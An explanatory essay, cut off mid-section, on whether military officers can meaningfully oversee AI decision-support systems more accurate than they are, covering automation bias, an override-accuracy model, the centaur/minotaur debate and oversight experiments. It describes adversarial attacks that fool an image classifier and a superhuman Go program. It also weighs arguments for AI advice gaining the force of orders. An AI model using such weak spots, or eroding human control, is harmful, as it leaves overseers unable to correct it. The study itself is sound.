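# Human oversight of machine teammates more competent than their military operators

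## What it means to oversee a more capable machine teammate

Human-machine teaming means organising military work so that people and AI systems share a task, each doing the parts it does better, with a person in charge. The machine teammate is the AI system, which can be an uncrewed vehicle or a program on a staff officer's computer. Armed forces want these systems because they work faster than people and, on some tasks, make fewer mistakes. They also want a human commander to supervise the systems and stop them when they go wrong. Both aims are reasonable, but they become hard to satisfy together once the machine's recommendations are better, on average, than anything the commander could produce or check.

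A staff officer in an air operations centre might have one minute to approve a program's plan to strike a set of targets, complete with aircraft, weapons, routes, refuelling and electronic jamming. Her staff would have needed about twenty minutes to write their own. This example is hypothetical, but its timings are close to those that Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports from a US Air Force trial, where software took under a minute and people about 19. The officer can confirm that the plan covers the right targets and uses aircraft she has. She probably cannot recompute the fuel, or work out whether an odd-looking route is a mistake or a clever way round an air-defence battery. She can still refuse the plan, but it is much less clear whether refusing would make the outcome better or worse.

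### Where the person decides

The program on her screen is a decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets, identifications or plans that a person may accept or reject. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed such systems, most of them American, and sorted their tasks into situational awareness (such as mapping friendly and enemy forces), planning and execution, and prediction. They left out software that controls a weapon directly, such as the guidance that steers a missile in its last seconds, because they were studying cases where a person uses the output to make a decision.

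In targeting, the software may merge feeds from several sensors, label the objects it finds as friendly or enemy, propose some of them as targets and pair each target with a weapon. A person then approves or refuses the pairing. In planning, a person first states an aim and the forces available, and the software returns one or more candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action. The commander picks one, changes it or sends them all back.

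The human makes a decision near the end of the process. By then the software has determined which sensor readings count as an object and which options to display, and people can't reject omissions they don't know about. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) warned that AI might filter information until only one rational choice remained, which would create "the illusion of a human made decision".

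Experience may not teach officers much about how good the software's output is, either. Probasco and colleagues point out that few models of tactics or operations have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. No one can fully predict what an enemy will do, so a sound plan can fail and a poor one can succeed. An officer who sees only the result may draw the wrong lesson about the software.

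### What teaming concepts promise

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 Joint Concept Note 1/18 sets out the case for human-machine teaming. People and machines have complementary strengths. Machines sort, count and classify large amounts of structured data without tiring, while people understand context and adapt when a situation resembles nothing in the training data. They also check each other. People watch for behaviour that departs from their aims and step in when events exceed the machine's abilities, and the machine monitors its operators' workload and takes on tasks when they have too many. A human stays in command, and risk "will remain a human responsibility". The US National Academies took a similar position in their 2021 report on human-AI teaming. According to the summary in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Human-AI Teaming*, AI will remain inadequate to operate alone in many complex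 and novel situations for the foreseeable future, and people will need to manage it carefully. The committee acknowledged that, although teammates are supposed to share goals, "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear", a remark that *'Human-AI Teaming'*, a review of the report, discusses.

Oversight depends on the person contributing something that the machine lacks. The UK Ministry of Defence illustrates this with a 2005 chess competition open to any mixture of people and computers. Two amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters with strong machines. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the amateurs' skill at coaching their computers to look deeply into positions. That skill still helped in 2005. The competence gap, the difference between the machine's accuracy on a task and its overseer's, makes it doubtful that the overseer can still contribute in this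 way.

The ministry limited the note to narrow AI, meaning systems that do specific tasks, and accepted that its assumptions would no longer hold if machines came to match the human brain at everything it does. But a machine can be far better than its overseer at planning air strikes long before then, so this caveat doesn't help the officer with one minute.

### Three kinds of competence gap

Competence gaps differ in what it would take to close them.

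A speed gap exists when the person could check the output, but not in the time available. With an hour and a few specialists, the officer might well find most of the errors in her strike plan. Checking gets harder when the machine produces many plans at once. In an earlier Air Force trial, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), software returned ten plans in about eight seconds, some with errors as subtle as the wrong sensor for the weather. Operators also have limited attention. The UK Ministry of Defence cites British trials from 2016 in which operators could cope with four or five uncrewed systems at once, provided that none of them needed concentrated attention. An operator who has to fly one aircraft through difficult terrain will ignore the others, even if he doesn't mean to.

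An accuracy gap exists when a person would be wrong more often than the machine even with unlimited time. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example from US Navy carriers. When the catapult launches an F/A-18, the pilot keeps his hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than he would and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. The Navy can establish beforehand that the computer is better because catapult launches are short and much the same every time, but nobody can rehearse a war often enough to do this.

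A knowledge gap exists when the output rests on something that the person cannot inspect at all. In the UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024), Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle give the easy case of a driver who can check a navigation device by looking out of the window and reading the street name. An operator has no similar way to check a deep neural network, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Even its developers struggle to trace how an input led to an output, and access to the code may not help anyone predict what it will do next. Asking a large language model to explain itself is risky. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cautions that such models can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications.

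More time closes a speed gap, and training may narrow an accuracy gap, but neither helps much when nobody can inspect the machine's reasons. The officer with the strike plan quite possibly faces all of these difficulties at once, and she would find it hard to tell them apart.

### Better on average, wrong in the case at hand

A machine that is more accurate than its overseer on average can still fail on cases that she would easily get right. The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces a well-known example in which an image classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After an adversarial program changed the pixels too slightly for a human to see, the classifier labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Even a child could have corrected this error, but an overseer who relied on the confidence score would have seen no reason to check.

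These failures can happen without an adversary. Probasco and colleagues warn that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ from their training. A model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, for example, might not work in Germany or Russia. Operators can easily see the drop in quality in some cases but not in others.

Cases like these are the reason to keep a weaker judge involved, but they are hard to exploit, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system labels 100 radar tracks as hostile or friendly and gets 95 right. An officer working alone gets 80 right, including three of the five that the machine gets wrong. They disagree on 21 tracks, of which she is right on three and the machine is right on 18. If she always defers to the machine, the team scores 95. If she overrides it at every disagreement, the team scores 80, the same as she would alone.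 To reach 98, she would have to override it on those three tracks and accept its labels on the other 18.

A person overrides a machine by rejecting or reversing its recommendation, and the override is false if the recommendation was correct. To avoid the 18 false overrides, the officer needs evaluative skill, the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, which is different from the ability to produce good ones. Her score of 80 does not measure how much evaluative skill she has.

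### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms: errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. The paper's military example of the second involves the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile. People may even trust the output despite evidence against it. The UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system over the sub-postmasters who ran its branches, and 736 of them were wrongfully prosecuted.

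*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable and performs well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, the result may be what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". So we should expect automation bias to get worse as machine teammates improve, even among conscientious officers.

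Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice when following it would have been right. Sterz and colleagues note that people override accurate outputs when they trust the system too little or their own abilities too much. In war, refusing the advice isn't always the safe choice, even though it often means that nobody fires. Wrongly overriding the machine can leave an incoming missile unopposed or replace a careful strike plan with a worse one. The UK Ministry of Defence allows that some highly automated weapons may one day comply better with the legal duties to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep force proportionate, in which case a state might find it hard to justify not using them.

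Calibrated trust lies between the two failures and means relying on the machine according to its actual accuracy in the case at hand. The difficulty is judging accuracy in the particular case. The UK Ministry of Defence lists familiarity among the things that build trust in a machine, as people grow more confident in a system the more often they see it work. An officer can learn from familiarity how good the planner usually is, but not whether tonight's plan is one of the bad ones. Kahn and colleagues trace calibration to the way a system presents information and to the procedures and policies of the organisation that uses it, as well as to individual judgement.

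Deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. The UK Ministry of Defence warned in 2018 that unpractised skills fade. It also warned that automated systems tend either to fail outright at their limits or to hand over the problem at a moment of high stress, to a person who has not followed events closely enough to act in time. Deskilling widens the competence gap by making people less capable. A staff that no longer writes plans will presumably get worse at writing them. It may also get worse at recognising bad ones, though not necessarily, because writing plans and evaluating them are different skills.

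### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, for example through a working stop button or the authority to disregard a recommendation. A stop button that does nothing gives the person only a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what might go wrong, and which action would help. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, as does a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Someone with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and has no stronger motive to let it pass.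 An officer who must file a report after every override, and who doubts that she could justify one, may approve a bad plan.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition of effective oversight because it works through the conditions the definition already includes, but they doubt that a person without it could be effective at all.

The officer with the strike plan keeps her causal power when the planner improves, because the reject button still works and she still has the authority to press it. An extreme speed gap can reduce that power if she has only a split second to intervene. The planner's skill does not by itself weaken her self-control or her intentions, although long reliance on it may. But she loses epistemic access. A speed gap leaves her too little time to acquire it, an accuracy gap makes her own judgement a poorer guide than the output she is judging, and a knowledge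 gap puts the reasons for the plan out of reach. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a later framework, leads to much the same result. In it, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work, and a competence gap leaves only the interventions undamaged.

The loss need not be total. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and ask only for enough knowledge to achieve the purpose. If the officer heard an hour ago that an allied unit had moved into the area, and nobody has entered the move in the system, she is the better judge on that point, however good the planner is. Without such private information, she does not know when to use her power to intervene, and using it can do damage. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes the risks that human intervention introduces among those that oversight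 should reduce.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this account, an officer without epistemic access does not bear that responsibility, whatever her orders state. The UK Ministry of Defence still assigns the risk to a human, and Kahn expects armed forces to write rules that hold commanders and operators responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, as they do when a ship runs aground. They are free to do so, and Sterz and colleagues caution against reading their definition as a legal one. But a ship's captain can usually read the chart, whereas the officer would answer for a plan that she could stop but had no adequate means of judging.

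## Theory: when a weaker judge can correct a stronger one

The officer with the strike plan can easily avoid false overrides by approving everything. This takes no time and, if the planner is more accurate than she is, gives better results than relying on her own judgement. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that in many studies where AI advice improved people's decisions, the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have improved by always following it. This raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, ethical and legal considerations aside. Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that the people appointed as overseers are the ones whose imperfections the system is there to overcome.

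### Centaurs and minotaurs

Armed forces mostly picture a person in charge of the machine. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which people direct machines, as a centaur's human head directs its horse's body. One of his examples is C-RAM, a radar-controlled Gatling gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. The gun can engage targets without supervision, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

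Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the reverse. A minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, and in a minotaur team an AI chooses the goals and people carry them out. Part of their case is that software already does well at planning, sorting and ranking, whereas robots still struggle with mud, snow and anything that needs dexterous hands. The officer who picks the target is therefore easier to replace than the soldiers who haul and load the gun. Amazon's warehouses already work like this, with algorithms deciding what to ship and workers fetching it.

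Sparrow and Henschke argue that an AI drawing on many sensors has a better vantage point than a soldier on the ground, so it may be wrong for him to act against its advice. Once the AI performs well enough, a soldier who insists on his own judgement endangers himself and the people around him. Faster battles also leave less time to question its advice. They conclude that these pressures, together with automation bias, will eventually give an AI's advice the psychological force of orders, and perhaps the institutional force too. They suspect that C-RAM is already a minotaur, because the person who authorises its fire is unlikely to contradict it.

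The machine's better vantage point is a reason for soldiers to defer to it, and that reason gets stronger as the machine improves. Automation bias can also explain why soldiers will defer, but it doesn't justify deferring.

Sparrow and Henschke concede that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is "undoubtedly overdrawn", and they hope that a human officer would command any AI squad leader. They consider an AI general infeasible for now, because nobody can simulate real weapons, units and terrain accurately enough to train one. They are also uneasy about giving machines the authority to send people to their deaths, although they find it hard to say how this differs from what human commanders already do.

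Scharre replied to Sparrow in *AI* (2023), a US Army War College podcast. For a time, the best chess players were people paired with computers, like the two amateurs who won in 2005. Scharre conceded that this is no longer true and that the human now "just gets in the way". Kasparov has moved to what he calls a shepherd model, in which a person picks the right program for the job and lets it choose the moves.

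Scharre defends human control by arguing that societies can choose how to use a technology, and that there may be tasks only people should do, even if machines would do them better. His example is decisions about the use of force, which he considers the essence of the military profession. Sparrow shares the concern but doubts that societies will remain free to choose. If an adversary commits fully to AI command and wins battles with it, others will find it hard to refuse to do the same on the grounds that taking orders from machines is dehumanising.

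The two of them disagree less about how good machines will become than about how much war allows anything besides performance to matter. Neither offers a way to tell when a human reviewer has started to make decisions worse, but for a choice between two options, a few lines of algebra are enough to work this out.

### The override condition

Suppose a machine labels a radar track as hostile or friendly and is right with probability *a*. A reviewer can accept the label or reverse it. Let *h* be the probability that she reverses a wrong label, and *f* the probability that she reverses a right one, so that *f* is her rate of false overrides. The final label is correct if the machine was right and she left it alone, or if the machine was wrong and she reversed it. The accuracy of the pair is therefore

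*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

Without her it would be *a*. She improves on the machine only if the errors she removes, (1 − *a*)*h*, outnumber the errors she adds, *af*. That gives the condition

*f* < *h*(1 − *a*)/*a*

If a reviewer catches half of the machine's mistakes (*h* = 0.5) and the machine is 80% accurate, she can reverse up to 12.5% of its correct labels before she does more harm than good. At 95% accuracy the limit is 2.6%, and at 99% it is only 0.5%, or about one in 200. The limit falls even though her skill is unchanged, because a more accurate machine leaves fewer mistakes for her to catch and more correct labels for her to reverse wrongly.

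The condition also means that more than half of her overrides have to be right. If a reviewer caught half the errors of a 99% accurate machine but also reversed one in 20 of its correct labels, about ten of every eleven overrides would be wrong, and the pair's accuracy would fall to 94.55%.

The officer with 100 radar tracks fails this test because she makes 18 false overrides and would need to make fewer than three to pass. Making her errors independent of the machine's would not help. Suppose she is right 80% of the time whatever the machine says, and always substitutes her own answer. She then corrects 80% of its wrong labels and reverses 20% of its right ones. The pair's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 80%, which is the same as hers without the machine.

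### When some errors cost more than others

Counting errors treats a wrongful strike and a wrongly withheld strike as equally bad, which few commanders would accept. Suppose the machine recommends strikes, the reviewer can only veto them, and a wrongful strike is *R* times as bad as a wrongly withheld one. Her vetoes then do more good than harm if *f* < *Rh*(1 − *a*)/*a*. With *R* at 10, a reviewer who catches half the wrongful strikes of a 99% accurate machine can veto up to 5.1% of the correct ones before her vetoes do more harm than good. The reviewer who reverses one correct recommendation in 20 is now just within that limit.

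Air defence may reverse the ratio. If a missile is heading for a ship, wrongly withholding a shot may lose the ship and its crew, whereas a wrongful shot may waste only an interceptor. If withholding is ten times as bad, the permitted rate of false vetoes at 99% accuracy drops to 0.05%, or about one in 2,000 correct recommendations. But if airliners or friendly aircraft are nearby, a wrongful shot could kill everyone on board one of them, and the ratio may reverse again. The same rule for human review would therefore not suit both a ship under attack and a battery beside a civilian air route.

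Reviewing also takes time. A reviewer who never overrides a correct recommendation, and who catches half the mistakes of a 99% accurate machine, prevents one error in every 200 recommendations. If each review takes a minute, she spends more than three hours for every error she prevents. That time is well spent if the error is an attack on a hospital and the targets can wait. It is harder to justify if each minute gives a rocket launcher time to move.

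### Knowing when to object

A reviewer can't choose *h* and *f* separately. If she objects more readily, she will catch more mistakes but also spoil more correct answers. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to oversight. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily she reports an error on given evidence. Sensitivity is close to evaluative skill, and bias determines how much good or harm she does at a given sensitivity.

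Rearranged, the override condition is *h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). If the machine is 80% accurate, her evidence justifies an override only if it is more than four times as likely to turn up when the machine is wrong as when it is right. The threshold rises to 19 times at 95% accuracy and 99 times at 99%. An officer who has just heard that an allied unit moved into the target area may well have evidence that strong, but an odd-looking route alone probably isn't enough.

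An 80% accurate reviewer can therefore still help a 95% accurate machine if she is very selective about when she overrides it. The last column of the table shows the best she could do under standard assumptions: her evidence is independent of the machine's, it follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong labels, and both kinds of error are equally bad.

| Machine's accuracy | Highest *f* allowed if *h* is 50% | Pair's accuracy if an 80% reviewer always substitutes her answer | Pair's accuracy if she overrides at the best threshold |
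|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 80% | 86.3% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 80% | 95.5% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 80% | 99.01% |

When the machine is 95% accurate, she does best when she catches only 18% of its errors and reverses about 0.5% of its correct labels. At 99%, she adds roughly one extra correct decision in 8,000.

A real officer probably could not find this threshold, because she would need to know both the machine's accuracy and her own. With a 95% machine, she would also have to hold back in about 94 of every 100 cases where she disagreed with it, which is a lot to ask of someone whose job is to intervene. Experiments are needed to show how often people override correct advice in practice. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, written with Lushenko and Sparrow, Henschke suggests that armed forces could teach people when to question an AI's commands and when to trust them, as they came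 to teach the laws of armed conflict. The difficult part is teaching them to tell these cases apart. Training that only makes officers readier to object shifts their bias, and would probably make the results worse when they work with a 99% machine.

The way a system presents its output may also shift the bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they answered yes, while those with only the exploration tools needed about as much as people working alone. People with only the exploration tools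 also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people who saw a bare recommendation.

A targeting display with the same effect would make officers quicker to confirm a target without making them better at recognising one. Word puzzles differ greatly from targeting, though. Benk and Miller claim that experts are just as susceptible, but their evidence comes from lay participants who differed in how much they knew about the task.

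### How different the errors have to be

Assuming independent errors is generous, because the same blurred image may mislead both the officer and the machine. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied how much shared errors matter in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They had 145 people and five neural networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. They then used a statistical model to combine the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each.

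People and networks made rather different mistakes. The correlation between their underlying confidence scores was around 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A network that was less accurate than a person could therefore be a more useful second opinion than another person, and a person could be more useful to a network than a second, more accurate network. But this held only when the difference in accuracy fell within what Steyvers and colleagues call a relatively narrow band. Even if human and machine errors had been entirely uncorrelated, the weaker partner could have fallen only so far behind before losing this advantage.

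The mathematics explains the limit. Let *M* be the strength of the machine's evidence and *H* that of the person's, both measured against the noise in their judgements, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. In the model, the square of their combined strength is

(*H*² + *M*² − 2*ρHM*)/(1 − *ρ*²)

This exceeds *M*², the machine's own figure, by (*H* − *ρM*)²/(1 − *ρ*²). The person adds nothing when *H* equals *ρM*, because her view is then only a noisier copy of the machine's, and an ideal combiner would give it no weight.

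The same formula can compare an 80% accurate officer with a second machine. This example assumes a choice between two labels, a 95% accurate machine, and the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions (0.33 between person and machine, 0.71 between machines). Adding the officer raises accuracy to 95.3%, while adding a second 95% accurate machine raises it to 96.2%. If the officer's errors were uncorrelated with the machine's, adding her would raise accuracy to 96.8%, more than the second machine does. (This is higher than the 95.5% in the table because here the machine also reports its confidence in each case, so her view can count for more when that confidence is low.) The correlations come from photographs of animals and everyday objects, so these figures are not forecasts for radar. They do suggest that a weaker reviewer helps most when she has information the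 machine lacks, and much less when she only looks at the same screen.

These gains also depend on who combines the judgments. Steyvers and colleagues used software that had learned from cases with known answers how far to trust each party, whereas the officer has to decide for herself whether to object. Confidence ratings helped a great deal. On the most distorted images, pairs of one person and one network scored 63.6% when the software used only their labels, and 74.8% when it also used both parties' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes. A system with only approve and reject buttons doesn't record how confident the officer is. Even if it did, a force would need many past cases with known answers to weigh her confidence properly, and such cases are rare in war.

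*Systems with Human Monitors* models a person and an automated monitor as partly correlated sources of evidence. Designers usually set the monitor's alarm threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. In the model, this threshold is not the best one for the monitor and its operator together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the operator responds to alarms. The machine that scores highest when tested alone may therefore not be the best one to pair with an operator.

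### Accuracy where it counts

The argument for deference depends on *a*, measured as the machine's accuracy on the recommendations under review, which can be very different from its overall accuracy. For example, a machine might classify 1,000 tracks, of which ten are hostile. It correctly labels nine of the ten as hostile, but also labels nine friendly aircraft as hostile. With ten errors in 1,000, it is 99% accurate, yet half of its 18 recommendations to fire are wrong. For those recommendations *a* is 0.5, and a reviewer helps as long as she vetoes wrong ones more often than right ones, even if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

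Accuracy can also change between the test range and the battlefield. Suppose a machine that scored 99% in trials meets an unfamiliar kind of decoy and falls to 70%. A reviewer who catches half of its errors could now reverse up to 21% of its correct answers without lowering overall accuracy, up from 0.5% in trials. An officer with the same reviewing habits could therefore reduce accuracy in familiar conditions and improve it against the decoys. To benefit from this, she has to notice that conditions have changed, which is a different task from judging each recommendation and may be easier. She might know that the enemy has new equipment, or that smoke has covered the area, without being able to tell which labels are wrong.

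### An enemy who looks for weak spots

Unlike nature, an enemy will try to choose the cases that a machine handles worst. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human professional. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won without playing Go well, mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring while KataGo failed to detect the danger. Human experts could learn the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

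KataGo's average strength against ordinary opponents did not predict how it would fare against this one. A person who would lose to KataGo in a normal game could presumably have flagged the danger if she knew the trick, so a much weaker player can sometimes correct a much stronger one. Without that knowledge, she would have thought KataGo was winning until shortly before it lost the ring.

This weakness has been hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried training KataGo on positions that contained the trick, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and giving it a different type of neural network. Some of these measures stopped the original attack, but none withstood new attackers trained against the repaired program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the same trick. Go has fixed rules and a board that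 both sides can see in full, so a Go program should be easier to defend than a targeting system that faces camouflage and decoys.

This weakens the argument for deference but doesn't reverse it, because an enemy can also deceive the reviewer, or make genuine targets look suspicious so that she vetoes them. A human reviewer gives the most protection when a deception that works on the machine doesn't also work on her. Steyvers and colleagues' point about correlation applies here too, but in this case an enemy is trying to raise the correlation.

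### Choices without a right answer

The override condition requires a fact that makes each recommendation right or wrong, such as whether a track is a fighter or an airliner. Nobody can score a machine in the same way on whether destroying a bridge is worth the likely deaths of four civilians. A developer could train a program on senior officers' past decisions, but its accuracy would then measure agreement with those officers. Langer and colleagues meet a similar difficulty when they extend signal detection to unfair outputs, since someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count errors against it.

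Scharre's case for reserving some tasks for people is strongest here. Despite his doubts about who will be in charge, Sparrow agrees on one such task, and told the US Army War College that nobody should start a war because a machine chose to. In the later podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, he said that machines will not do ethics, feel regret, stand trial for war crimes, or explain to a family why their son is dead.

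Most military recommendations mix facts with values, so this protects less human judgement than it may seem to. A strike-planning system may estimate the number of civilians near a bridge far better than the officer can. But it also has to weigh their lives against the value of the bridge, and whoever configured it has already set that weighting, perhaps without noticing. The ratio of ten wrongly withheld strikes to one wrongful strike is a similar choice. An officer can defer to the machine's estimate and still insist on her commander's weighting, but only if the system shows the two separately.

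Sparrow and Henschke reply that context often makes the hard judgements manageable. In a particular area, every enemy tank or submarine may be a legitimate target, so the machine only has to recognise one. This is plausible for some battles, but a person still has to decide that the area qualifies and notice when it no longer does. Someone could make the first decision in advance, as a limit on the machine.

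### Responsibility without control

Suppose the officer accepts the argument for deference and approves nearly everything, and one of the plans she approved kills an allied patrol. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that oversight can create an illusion of human control when it gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares a person in this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator protects the technical system by absorbing the blame when it fails.

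One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them obscures how automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they had to take over.

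The override condition makes the unfairness easy to measure. An 80% accurate reviewer overseeing a 99% accurate machine catches about 3% of its errors, even if she uses the best possible threshold. The other 97% go ahead with her approval on record, although nobody of her ability could have done better. An investigator who reviews one of those cases knowing how it ended will probably conclude that she should have noticed something.

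Blame of this kind may also change how she reviews. If she expects punishment for approving a wrongful strike and none for vetoing a good one, she herself could weigh the first error much more than ten times as heavily as the second, and she will veto more often than her commander would want. If she has to justify every veto to a superior who trusts the machine, she will be under pressure to veto less.

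Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to assign responsibility to a human further up the chain of command. That seems fairer than leaving it with the officer at the screen, provided it falls on the people who chose to field the machine, decided where to use it and gave her one minute per plan.

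## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

The override condition depends on how often a reviewer reverses a machine's wrong outputs and how often she reverses its right ones. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied both rates by giving people a machine that makes mistakes at points the experimenters chose. People follow most of the wrong advice in some experiments and very little of it in others. The tasks, machines and ways of counting differ so much that the percentages mean little unless one knows each experiment's design.

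### A cockpit aid that was sometimes wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were, so anyone in doubt only had to look at another part of the same screen.

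Many of the students didn't look. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

Participants estimated on average that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so a high opinion of the aid doesn't explain their behavior. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. People can apparently leave monitoring to a machine even when they have a fairly low opinion of it.

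The abstract of the 1999 paper emphasises that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, though, students with the aid got 88.67 right, more than the 83.68 for students without it but barely more than the 88 for the aid alone. By subtraction, students with the aid corrected about 47% of its errors and got wrong about 5.6% of the events it had handled correctly, just under the 6.4% that the override condition allows.

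In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka had some work alone and others in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. The second person made no significant difference, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction didn't help either. Participants still followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, so a colleague with no other duties might have caught more.

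Professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Holding some of them accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking. When explaining their decisions, pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had never appeared. An officer's sincere account of what she checked before approving a plan may therefore be unreliable.

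### Whether a better machine makes a worse reviewer

If people check a machine less carefully as it improves, some of the improvement is lost. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, conclude from this that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely.

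Automation that varies between high and low accuracy is both less accurate on average and less steady than consistently accurate automation. Either difference could keep people alert, so the comparison doesn't fully establish which one does. The distinction may not matter much for armed forces, because they want machines that are both accurate and steady.

The effect of a machine's mistakes also depends on the kind of help it gives. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people decide which friendly units should engage which enemy targets in a simulated command-and-control task. Some versions of the software only organised the relevant information, while others recommended what to do. When the more reliable software made mistakes, people's accuracy fell more if it had recommended decisions than if it had only organised information. When the less reliable software made mistakes, accuracy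 fell with both kinds of help.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) also found, in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, that the more of a task the automation did, the better the results were while it worked and the worse they were when it failed. The harm seemed most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, and software that produces a complete strike plan for an officer goes well beyond that point.

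A more accurate machine can still be safer even if it makes its reviewer less careful. Suppose a machine is 90% accurate and its reviewer misses half of its errors, so that five errors in every 100 recommendations get through. If a 99% accurate machine makes her so complacent that she misses 80% of its errors, fewer than one in 100 gets through. But she now catches only a fifth of the machine's errors instead of half, which will matter if it is used in conditions where it is much less than 99% accurate.

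Machines this accurate are hard to study in a laboratory. An experimenter would need to show a participant about 2,000 recommendations from a 99% accurate machine to see how they handle 20 errors, and the students in Skitka's experiment took over an hour to complete 100 events. Most experimenters therefore use machines that fail far more often than any armed force would accept. Their participants may well be more alert than an officer who has not seen an error for a month.

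### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple military task: telling their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. Five practice rounds had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of these rounds, they answered, then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

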